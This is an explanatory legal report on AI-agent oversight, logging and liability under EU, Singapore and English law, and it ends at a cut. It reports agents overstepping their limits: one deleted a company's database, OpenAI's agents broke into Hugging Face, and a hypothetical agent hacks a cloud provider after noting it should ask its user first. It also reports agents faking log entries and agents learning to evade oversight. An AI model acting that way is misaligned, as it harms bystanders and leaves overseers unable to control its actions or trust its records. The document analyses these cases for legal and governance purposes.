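The European Union has turned several measures that Singapore recommends into legal duties. Its AI Act requires human oversight and automatic logs for "high-risk" AI systems, though companies do not have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest. A separate law on defective products covers software and lets some injured people claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness.

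### When an agent is high-risk

The AI Act has no legal category for agents. It regulates AI systems whatever their internal design, so the rules for an agent depend on the field it works in, what it does and whose rights it affects (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026).

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a product that an outside body must check before sale, such as many medical devices, or if it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Nannini and colleagues apply these rules to common types of agent.

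| Agent | Typical work | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs and ranks candidates | Yes |
| Customer service | Answers questions and issues refunds | Only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Accounting | Processes invoices and triggers payments | Only if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Coding | Writes, tests and releases code | Not for that work alone |

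The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, although it did more damage than many recruitment agents will. The high-risk list is based on where AI makes decisions about people, which doesn't reliably indicate how much damage an agent can do.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same product can book flights and rank job applicants. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the sales page shows a recruiter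 using the product. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers mention recruitment or public-sector work in their marketing.

A provider can avoid the high-risk duties by clearly excluding high-risk uses of its product, but a customer who uses it that way anyway may take on those duties. If a travel agency uses a general assistant to rank job applicants against the provider's instructions, it changes the system's intended purpose and legally becomes the provider. A small agency is unlikely to realise this, and even less likely to be able to test the model.

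The draft guidelines also close two loopholes. Adding a person who approves an agent's decisions does not change the agent's classification, although a system that does only narrow or preparatory work can be exempt if it does not profile people. When several agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the European Commission treats them as one system. A provider could not split a recruitment agent into separate programs that read CVs, score them and send rejections, then claim that each does only a minor task. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

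The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets December 2, 2027 as the new date for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A provider could therefore release a recruitment agent in November 2027 and argue for years that each switch to a new model was too minor to end the exemption.

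### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

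Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column applies each item to an agent that screens job applicants.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it reads scanned CVs badly, and notice a sudden rise in rejections |
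| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Score some CVs before looking at the agent's scores |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means a strong candidate or just a complete form |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Halt it without leaving applicants invited to interviews that do not exist |

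Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border work.

Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, goes further and states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system cannot override. This resembles the market access rule's requirement that a broker keep exclusive control of its trading limits. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but does not create a duty by itself.

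The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better proof would be a named reviewer, that person's powers, the event that triggers a review, and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong. A reviewer without real powers becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

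### Can anyone follow an agent in real time?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before companies widely used agents built on language models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly because people deploy them to work without supervision. The Act also assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, but an agent may encounter new tools and tasks every day.

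Clause 4(d) is harder to apply when an agent acts than when it only makes a recommendation. A person can disregard a recommendation to reject an applicant because nothing has happened yet. If the agent has already emailed the rejection, a correction may arrive after the applicant has taken another job. The stop button in clause 4(e), like a trading firm's kill switch, cannot reverse a completed act.

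The Act's actual wording weakens the objection. Article 14 does not require anyone to watch or approve each step, and paragraph 3 allows built-in measures suited to the system's autonomy. A provider could probably comply by building in strict limits, a reliable stop control and alerts about unusual behaviour. But the Act gives little guidance on which actions need a person's attention and when.

Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning may teach an agent to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI's agents faked log entries.

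### How people supervise agents

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined its use in February, when the default settings required users to approve each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users nevertheless approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. More experienced users gave the agent more freedom but did not intervene much more often. They may have learned to trust it or found the setting they preferred. The study measured how users behaved, so it does not show how many dangerous actions they missed.

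Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users who keep approval prompts on accept 97 per cent of them. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure proves little by itself. Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14* reports a more informative test, in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent) and an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

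On these numbers, adding a human approver to the classifier would probably achieve little. The classifier missed 116 commands. If people caught 13.6 per cent of those, they would stop about 16 more, or about six late in a session. This assumes that people and the classifier miss dangerous commands independently. People might catch more of the commands that the classifier misses, or fewer if those commands are subtle.

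Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it also reports that business customers using the automatic mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Testers may also have been less careful than someone protecting their own data. Even so, the gap is so large that a company relying on repeated prompts would struggle to call them an effective precaution. In a negligence case, it might have to explain why it did not also use a classifier.

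People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Hyrax cites Anthropic figures showing that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans. Recruiters and doctors may behave differently from programmers, so a provider of a high-risk agent would need to test how its own users behave.

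### Oversight before, during and after the act

One answer to the objection is to grade oversight by putting each check where a person can still change the outcome. Intervention during an act can work only if

d + r < w

where d is the time before a person gets an alert, r is the time that person needs to understand it and respond, and w is the time before the harm becomes irreversible. For PocketOS, w was about nine seconds as far as anyone watching could tell, so no human overseer could have helped. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletion raises w enough for an ordinary employee to cancel the command after lunch.

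| Stage | What people do | Recruitment agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | Set limits and approve irreversible steps | Approve the criteria and any batch of rejections | Nobody can anticipate every harmful act |
| During the act | Respond to alerts and stop the agent | Pause it when rejections suddenly double | The harm may happen too quickly |
| After the act | Review samples, correct errors and hear complaints | Re-read 50 rejected CVs a week and reinstate people | The person harmed may already have lost the job |

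Under this approach, the deployer would require approval before an agent sends rejection emails but could check the agent's private notes afterwards. It is difficult to decide which acts need approval first and which can be checked later.

Graded oversight seems compatible with Article 14, because paragraph 3 makes the required oversight depend on risk and autonomy. The duties in paragraph 4 would still apply, so a provider that relied entirely on preset limits would still need a way for people to monitor the agent and stop it.

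### The duty to keep logs

Reviewing what an AI system did depends on records. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify serious risks and major modifications and monitor the system in use, and they must let the provider keep track of it after sale. The AI Act leaves the exact contents open for most systems, but for remote biometric identification it lists a minimum, including when each search began and ended, which database the system searched, and who verified the match.

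Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty to keep those logs, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short for a lawsuit, because a person who learns in the eighth month why an agent rejected her may find that the company has lawfully deleted the evidence. Once a company expects a claim, it may have to keep the records longer, which is why the American attorneys general sent OpenAI their preservation letter.

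### One email, two logs

Consider a hospital that uses an agent to recruit nurses. On Monday, the recruitment manager allows it to send the names and email addresses of 12 shortlisted applicants to an outside agency, which will arrange interviews. The permission ends on Friday at 6 p.m. That evening, the agent emails the agency an applicant's whole file, including her health questionnaire. A bare log might contain only this:

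| Time on Friday | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21:06:58 | Open file 0417 | Permitted, completed |
| 21:07:03 | Find contact "interviews" | Permitted, completed |
| 21:07:09 | Send email with file 0417 attached | Permitted, completed |

The log proves that the agent sent a file, but the word "permitted" in the log means only that the software let the agent use the email tool. The log does not show what the file contained, who allowed the agent to share it, or whether anyone could have intervened.

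According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), people can use a log to answer a yes-or-no question about an event only if it has labels that connect the event to a legal category, such as "health data" or "external recipient". The log must also record the relevant relationships, such as where the information came from and whether a permission was still valid. A better log of the same email would add these fields.

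| Question | Field to record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What left the hospital? | Type of data, its source and the type of recipient | Health data from file 0417, sent outside |
| Who authorised the agent? | Person, time and task | Recruitment manager, Monday 09:12, "arrange interviews" |
| Under what limit? | Scope, expiry and any withdrawal | Names and addresses of 12 people; expired Friday 18:00; not withdrawn |
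| Could anyone have stopped it? | Person on duty, powers, time of alert and time available | Duty recruiter, able to cancel emails, alerted at 21:07:04, five seconds available |

The manager never authorised the agent to share health data, and her permission had expired more than three hours earlier. The duty recruiter had the power to cancel the email but no realistic chance to do so. Whoever connected the email tool without making it check the manager's limits now seems to be at fault. That might be the system provider or the hospital's technical staff, and a record of who configured the tool would show which.

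Janssen also describes two agents in a bank. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a company takeover, and the other is allowed to send messages to traders. Separate logs of the two agents would show only permitted acts. Only a record that traces information from the document to the message can show whether the confidential information leaked. Recording more tool calls of the same kind would not help.

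His argument concerns what a log can prove alone, but courts can also consider other evidence. In the hospital, an investigator could open the file, find the manager's instruction and check the staff rota. A bare log is still useful, but the applicant may have to pay someone to reconstruct the facts, and old instructions may have disappeared. Janssen plans to give experts three kinds of record and see which questions they can answer from each. He has not reported results, so nobody yet knows how much the extra fields help in practice.

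Extra fields can also be wrong. If the agent labels its own data, it might label the health questionnaire as an ordinary application form. The hospital's document system should supply the data label, and the approval system should supply the manager's limits.

### Privacy, cost and tampering

A detailed log can create a privacy problem. If the hospital copies every attachment into the log, dozens of technicians may gain access to applicants' health records. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for deciding how long to keep logs. The hospital could instead log the file's number and the label "health data", leave the questionnaire in its protected system, and let only investigators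 match the two.

Storing logs costs little. If an agent makes 5,000 tool calls a day and each enriched entry takes 2 kilobytes, six months of logs would fill about 1.8 gigabytes. Even keeping all the text that the model processed, at 400 kilobytes a call, would bring the total to only about 366 gigabytes, which would cost roughly $7 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. The larger expenses are labelling documents, connecting the approval system to the log and paying people to read the results.

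To make later changes detectable, a company can link log entries with a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the code for the previous one, and H is the function that combines them. If someone alters Friday's email entry, its code changes, and so does every code after it. An outsider who holds a copy of the latest code can detect the alteration.

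A hash cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, so it would not have exposed the entries that OpenAI's agents faked. The hospital could compare the agent's log with the email server's record, which the agent should not be able to alter. Janssen adds that even an accurate, unaltered log may not contain the fact a court needs.

### Claiming for a defective agent

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) gives individuals a claim against the manufacturer of a defective product. National laws must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and it counts a company that provides an AI system as the system's manufacturer. The developer of a defective model inside an agent can also be liable, as the maker of a component. Free and open-source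 software is exempt when its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning. Liability is strict, but the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes the defect and the link easier to prove.

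Suppose a woman asks a household agent to free up space on her laptop, and it deletes ten years of family photographs and their online copies. If she sues and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the provider to present the material in an understandable form.

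A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The provider fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

The directive's preamble extends the presumption of a defect for breaking safety rules to products that lack a logging function required by law. For a high-risk agent, a missing log could therefore help the victim prove a defect, even though it also deprives her of evidence. The household agent is probably not high-risk, so she would rely on the obvious malfunction. If she establishes a defect, and such defects typically cause that kind of loss, the court must also presume that the defect caused her loss.

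A further presumption applies to complex technology. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure, she need only show that it was likely, and the court must then presume it. The provider can rebut every presumption with its own evidence.

The provider might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Most countries allow this defence, but published reports of agents deleting files would weaken it. The provider cannot defend itself by showing that the agent was safe at launch if a later update under its control introduced the defect. It also cannot exclude its liability to her by contract, although her own carelessness may reduce her damages.

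It is unclear when one bad act by an agent with a good average record is a defect. The woman would argue that people are entitled to expect software to leave their photographs alone. If the agent can delete things permanently without asking, she has the better argument, because she can point to the missing confirmation step and does not have to explain the model's behaviour.

The directive's biggest limit is the kind of loss it covers.

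| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the person also uses the data for work |
| Financial loss with no injury or damage to property or data | No |
| Invasion of privacy or discrimination, by itself | No |

None of the four agent incidents would obviously have led to a successful claim, even if the directive had applied. Only people can claim, so the companies PocketOS and Hugging Face could not have. Heyneman's loss at Davos was purely financial, and Shambaugh's complaint was about his reputation. The directive will matter more when agents control cars, household machines or medical treatment.

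### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The product rules also do little about a careless deployer. If a safe agent does harm because a company gave it too much access or ignored its alerts, the victim normally has to bring a negligence claim under national law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier, then announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

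The proposal would have left national standards of care in place and changed how victims prove a breach. If a victim had a plausible case, a court could have ordered a provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before the victim sued. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty. Once a victim proved a relevant breach and showed that the AI's output had caused the damage, a court could also have presumed that the breach had led to the output, if this was reasonably likely.

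A lender's agent might wrongly rate a woman as a poor credit risk, so that she pays €3,000 more in interest elsewhere. Assessing her creditworthiness is a high-risk use, but the Product Liability Directive does not cover her financial loss. Under the withdrawn proposal, she could have sought the lender's logs. If they showed that the lender had ignored its duty to monitor the agent, the court could have presumed that this failure led to the bad rating. Today her claim would depend on her country's rules about evidence and financial loss, and on whether its courts treat a breach of Article 26 as carelessness toward her.

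Other laws, such as the GDPR, fill part of the gap. The nurse whose health data leaked can claim compensation under the GDPR, and the hospital has to prove that it was not responsible. The withdrawn proposal would have helped PocketOS's customers less than its title suggests, because its right to disclosure covered only high-risk systems. For other AI, its presumption of causation applied only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

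## A worked negligence case from Singapore, with English law beside it

Unless legislation makes the claim easier, someone harmed by an AI agent has to prove every element of ordinary negligence. In May 2026, a working group convened by IMDA applied those elements to a hypothetical case in which an AI personal assistant breaks into a cloud provider's servers to book its user a class. Two months later, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which addresses many of the same questions under English law.

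Neither document binds a court. The Singapore paper records where the group agreed and disagreed. The group included academics, lawyers in private practice, and people from OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. English judges have directly adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, so they may well follow this one.

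### Alice's class

Company Y provides an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its terms forbid illegal uses and state that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice gives the agent a secure link to a document, hosted by cloud provider Z, that contains her name, phone number and credit card details. The card has a payment limit. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, unless she has explicitly told it otherwise.

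One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class. Booking opens at midnight, when Z is down for maintenance, as its service agreement allows. The agent cannot open the document, so it hacks into Z's servers, although Z has taken industry-standard security measures. The attack keeps Z offline longer and costs it money. It also accidentally makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. Before the attack, the agent writes in its reasoning that the hack is a high-impact action it would normally raise with Alice. It goes ahead because she is asleep and the class might soon be full.

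Z and the strangers could seek compensation by suing Alice, Company Y, the developer of the underlying model, or the tool provider whose software carries out the agent's clicks. If Alice has an account with Z, Z may also have a contract claim against her, but the strangers have no contract with any of the four.

The story is more plausible now than it may have seemed in May. Sebastian Heyneman's agent had already committed him to a sponsorship while he slept, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a test.

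### Can a company owe a duty to strangers?

The group generally agreed that all four could foresee their carelessness harming people like Z and the strangers. Proximity, the closeness of the relationship between the two sides, was harder to decide. Singapore's test comes from *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007), in which a builder claimed that the agency supervising its project had certified too little of its work for payment. The Court of Appeal found no duty of care, largely because the builder's contract with the government already gave it a way to dispute the sums. Alice's strangers have no such contract, but they also have no relationship with Company Y.

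If Y owes them a duty, it seems to owe one to everybody whose data is on any computer its agent can reach. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo had to decide whether an auditor must compensate a lender who had relied on its mistaken report, and he warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". According to the legal scholar Murphy, this fear has made courts most reluctant to impose a duty in cases of psychiatric harm and purely financial loss.

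Some members of the group thought control could supply the missing closeness, because someone who decides how an agent works and where it operates should have its potential victims in mind. The English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) supports this view. Officers supervising young offenders on an island went to bed, and the boys escaped and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the officers owed the yacht's owners a duty of care, because they controlled the boys and damage to nearby boats was a likely result of an escape. The duty did not extend to everyone, since the boys could reach only a limited number of yachts.

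An agent with a web browser has no such neighbourhood, so a court would need another way to limit the duty. It could start with the services the agent uses for its tasks. Y knows that its agent will log in to services like Z's, so Z has a fairly strong case for proximity. The people whose documents Z holds are less directly connected to Y. A court might include them because exposing stored data is an obvious result of breaking into a storage company.

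The English Statement distinguishes between developers by how narrow their product is. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the Statement's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The radiologist owes the patient a duty with or without the tool. The tool's developer may owe one too, if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect and would cause harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is much less likely to owe a duty, because people can use the model for almost anything and it may be hard to show that a particular use was foreseeable.

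Company Y fits neither description well. Like the maker of the scanning tool, it has built an application, but one for daily life in general. If breadth makes harm harder to foresee, Y has a reason to promise that its agent can do everything. The EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, treat broad marketing as a reason to place a provider under the high-risk rules.

A&O Shearman also reports two less obvious ways for a duty to arise in England. In one, a company that has sent out updates to deal with risks may have taken on a duty to users by doing so. Companies still have reason to keep updating, because one that leaves a known fault alone is more likely to cause harm and to lose the resulting claim.

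The other is creating a "source of danger". In *Begum v Maran* (2021), a shipbroker had sold an old tanker that ended up in a Bangladeshi breaking yard, where a worker fell to his death. The Court of Appeal thought it at least arguable that the broker owed him a duty, because the broker knew how dangerous such yards were. The Taskforce expects few AI cases of this kind, and compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer that knows some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misused AI could do far more damage than a knife. The comparison also does not fit Alice's case, because nobody misused the agent.

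### When the only loss is money

Z and the strangers have another problem, because nobody was injured and no physical object was obviously damaged. The English rule is clearest in *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972). Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory, which damaged the metal in its furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from further batches while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

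Z's extra downtime resembles the £1,767 loss. Z would have a stronger claim if it could show that the attack had damaged its equipment, but it is less clear whether corrupted data would count as damaged property. English courts make an exception where a defendant has taken responsibility for a claimant's finances, for example by giving advice that it knows the claimant will rely on. Company Y gave Z no advice, so in England Z's claim could fail on this ground however careless Y had been.

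Singapore's courts are more flexible because *Spandeck* set one test for every kind of loss. Z would not face a separate rule against claims for financial loss, though it would still have to show proximity. This may be the most important difference between the two countries in Alice's case.

The strangers might have a stronger claim under data protection law, which both documents leave out. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the English High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim against a shop whose systems had been hacked, partly because data protection legislation already covered the shop's duties. But that legislation mainly helps claims against organisations that hold personal data, such as Z, and Z seems to have taken proper precautions.

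The obstacle arises because the harm is financial. If the agent had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the patient's family would not have to argue about financial loss.

### Who could have prevented it

For breach, the group began with what each party controlled, then asked which precautions it could reasonably have taken.

| Party | What it controlled | Possible precautions | Difficulty |
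|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and built-in guardrails | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclose how reliably it asks for confirmation | Does not know how others will use the model |
| Tool provider | How the browser software works and who can use it | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful | The software did exactly what the agent selected |
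| Company Y | The agent's instructions, tools and approval features | Test for disobedience and illegal acts, and add safeguards if the results are poor | Has little power over the model's basic behaviour |
| Alice | The task, her instructions and any approvals | Tell the agent to ask first, and watch what it does | Would have to stay awake |
| Cloud provider Z | Its own security | Perhaps use tests that keep automated visitors out | May not have expected agents to use its service |

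The strangers controlled only where they kept their documents.

Members disagreed about how much to expect of the model's developer. Some would limit its responsibility to general risks, such as invented facts, bias and data leaks, and leave the risks of particular uses to the companies that choose them. Others replied that the developer has the most control over the model and should build in strong protections for everyone else. The two views lead to much the same result in Alice's case because hacking is a general risk. An agent should not hack into computers whether it is booking classes or paying invoices.

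Company Y looks the most exposed to liability. Alice's payment limit on the card would have held whatever the agent decided, but her request to be asked first was only text in a prompt, which the agent might not follow. Y could have built an approval step that the agent could not skip.

That is harder than it sounds for an agent that uses a screen, because the browser software receives commands such as "click here", and a click that books a class looks like a click that helps break into a server. Y would need another program to judge the purpose of a series of clicks, and that program would make mistakes.

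Testing for this particular failure would be easier. Documents are often unavailable, so Y could have removed the document in a few thousand trial runs and watched what the agent did. Y could also have designed the agent to stop and send a message whenever it lost access to something. Under Learned Hand's formula, much of the burden of this precaution is the risk that Alice misses a class, which is small compared with the strangers' losses.

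### How much care Alice owed

Because Y sells its agent to the general public, the group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". Members thought sorting users into many skill levels would be unwieldy. But the law can still hold some people to a higher standard than others, as it does when it distinguishes executive from non-executive directors.

Alice would probably meet the standard. She repeated her safeguard with every task and gave an example of what she meant. Z's service agreement allowed for maintenance, but few ordinary users would read that and predict a break-in. The group was less sure whether she also had to monitor the agent. It might do something unexpected at any moment, so she would have to watch it constantly. That would defeat the purpose of using it to make a booking at midnight, and would repeat Uber's mistake of relying on constant human monitoring.

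As an alternative, the group discussed matching the level of oversight to the risk, which is roughly what Alice had asked for. Her request failed because nothing enforced it.

The English Statement pays more attention to people who use AI at work. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) notes that when a court decides whether to reduce a user's own damages, it will be important whether the user is commercial and how far they checked the AI's output. If the agent had lost Alice's money instead of Z's, a court might therefore be less likely to reduce her damages than those of a travel company using the same product.

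### Choosing AI, or choosing not to

A company can be careless before an agent does anything. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the Taskforce expects courts to ask which AI the defendant deployed and tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether using AI at all was reasonable. Singapore's group also thought a deployer might breach its duty by choosing the wrong task for an agent.

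A gym could use an ordinary waiting list program to let customers reserve places at midnight. That program cannot make a new plan when a file is missing, so it cannot resort to hacking. If the gym used an agent with an open web browser instead, it would have to explain why the agent needed the extra freedom. Alice has a better excuse for using an agent, because she cannot redesign the gym's booking system.

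The Statement is more detailed about professionals. Legal Futures reports that they should investigate an AI system before using it for clients, particularly if it is new or comes from an untested provider. They should test whether it suits the task, be able to explain broadly how it works, and check its output for errors and bias. A solicitor who puts confidential information into an insecure system is very likely to be in breach. Mandagere adds that telling the client about the AI does not excuse careless use.

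The Taskforce also thinks a professional could be negligent for *not* using AI. Legal Cheek (2026) lists the Taskforce's examples: a radiologist who ignores an accurate, affordable tool for finding tumours; an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for anomalies in more transactions than people could check by hand; and a solicitor in a large commercial dispute who never tells the client that AI could help review the documents.

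Suppose radiologists at a hospital find 85 of every 100 tumours unaided and 95 with a tool that costs £5 a scan. A radiologist who refused to use it would need a good reason. The *Bolam* test would protect her only while a responsible body of radiologists had logical reasons to work without the tool. As more hospitals adopted it, she would find fewer experts to support her.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out that this may conflict with the demand for human oversight. If the tool is more accurate than the radiologist, she may do harm whenever she overrules it, but she may also be negligent if she accepts its results without thinking. The firm advises clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it, how its answer applied to the patient, and why they agreed. It advises them to record disagreements just as carefully,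 since a patient might sue over those too.

A&O Shearman notes that professionals normally choose their own tools, and expects liability mainly where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome. The Taskforce's three examples also involve tools that find things for a person to review. They give little support for requiring a firm to use an agent that acts without review, because the firm would have to weigh the agent's benefits against the harm it might do before anyone noticed. Singapore's paper does not discuss whether failing to use AI could be negligent.

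### Disclaimers and warnings

In its terms, Company Y warns Alice that the agent may act unexpectedly and makes her responsible if it does. Z and the strangers never agreed to those terms. Contracts generally bind only the people who make them, so Y cannot use its agreement with Alice to take away the strangers' claims.

A disclaimer can sometimes prevent a duty from arising outside a contract, if the other side has seen it. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that a careless reference could create liability, but the bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility". The agency had been told of this disclaimer before it relied on the reference, whereas nobody had told Z anything about Y's agent.

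The group recognised that a disclaimer might limit Y's duty, but worried about what would happen if every company used one. The developer would pass the risk to Y, Y would pass it to Alice, and Alice could not negotiate with either of them. Members asked whether disclaimers should "stop" at some point. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act already restricts some disclaimers, as the Consumer Rights Act 2015 does for consumers in England.

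Warnings are more useful when people can learn from them what to do differently. Alice can't tell from "Agents can act unpredictably" which precaution to take. If Y had written that the agent sometimes gets around access controls when it cannot open a file, she could have typed her details into the task instead of sharing a link. But a general-purpose agent can go wrong in so many ways that a full list would be too long to read. The group asked companies to describe an agent's limits in plain language, and not to exaggerate its reliability while relying on sweeping disclaimers.

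A specific warning can also count against the company that gives it. If Y knew that its agent bypassed access controls, a court would ask why it sold the agent in that condition. Warning Alice would protect the strangers only if she changed how she used the agent.

English law firms see similar problems. A&O Shearman calls application developers a "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass liability down to customers or up to the model's developer. The Statement gives disclaimers more effect when a chatbot makes a false statement. A company that clearly labels an answer as AI-generated and unreviewed is less likely to be responsible for its accuracy. That approach works because the reader can decide not to believe the chatbot, but Z had no such choice about the break-in.

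A victim who ignores a warning can receive lower damages. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's examples of a user who disregards instructions or fails to step in "when errors first emerged". Neither ground would reduce the strangers' damages, since they had no warning and could not have stepped in.

### What the agent's written reasoning proves

Z must also prove that someone's carelessness caused its loss. The agent's reasoning seems to help Alice. If Y argues that her instructions were too vague, she can answer that the agent had identified the hack as something to ask her about and did it anyway, so better instructions would have made no difference.

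That goes a little too far, because the reasoning shows only that one instruction failed. The agent might still have obeyed a stronger one, such as "if you can't reach me, do nothing". The reasoning is better evidence against Y and the developer, because it suggests that the model could recognise that an act was serious and still not reliably stop.

IMDA warns that courts should not treat such reasoning as a record of how the model reached its decision, because the model may leave out things that influenced it. The paper cites research on both sides, including *Chain-of-Thought is Not Explainability* by Barez and colleagues and METR's argument that reasoning can be very informative even when it is not fully faithful.

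The timing of an agent's explanation also matters. The PocketOS agent explained the deletion afterwards, when the company's founder asked, whereas Alice's agent wrote its reasons before it acted. A model uses its earlier text when it produces the next step, and a long attack is hard to carry out without some written plan. A court could therefore be fairly confident that Alice's agent planned the break-in. It should be more cautious about accepting that fear of missing the class was the real reason.

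A negligence claim does not depend on the agent's motive. The claimant has to show what a careful company would have done and that this would have prevented the harm. The group thought that more reliable methods, such as examining the model's internal computations, might be needed, but these would make the case more expensive.

### Running the night again

According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce suggests a more practical kind of evidence, in which experts could run simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. An expert could give the agent Alice's task a thousand times with her document unavailable, then repeat the test with an approval step in place. This isn't possible in surgery, because nobody can operate on the same patient twice to see whether another treatment would have worked.

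If p₀ is the rate of break-ins without the approval step and p₁ the rate with it, the share that the step prevents is

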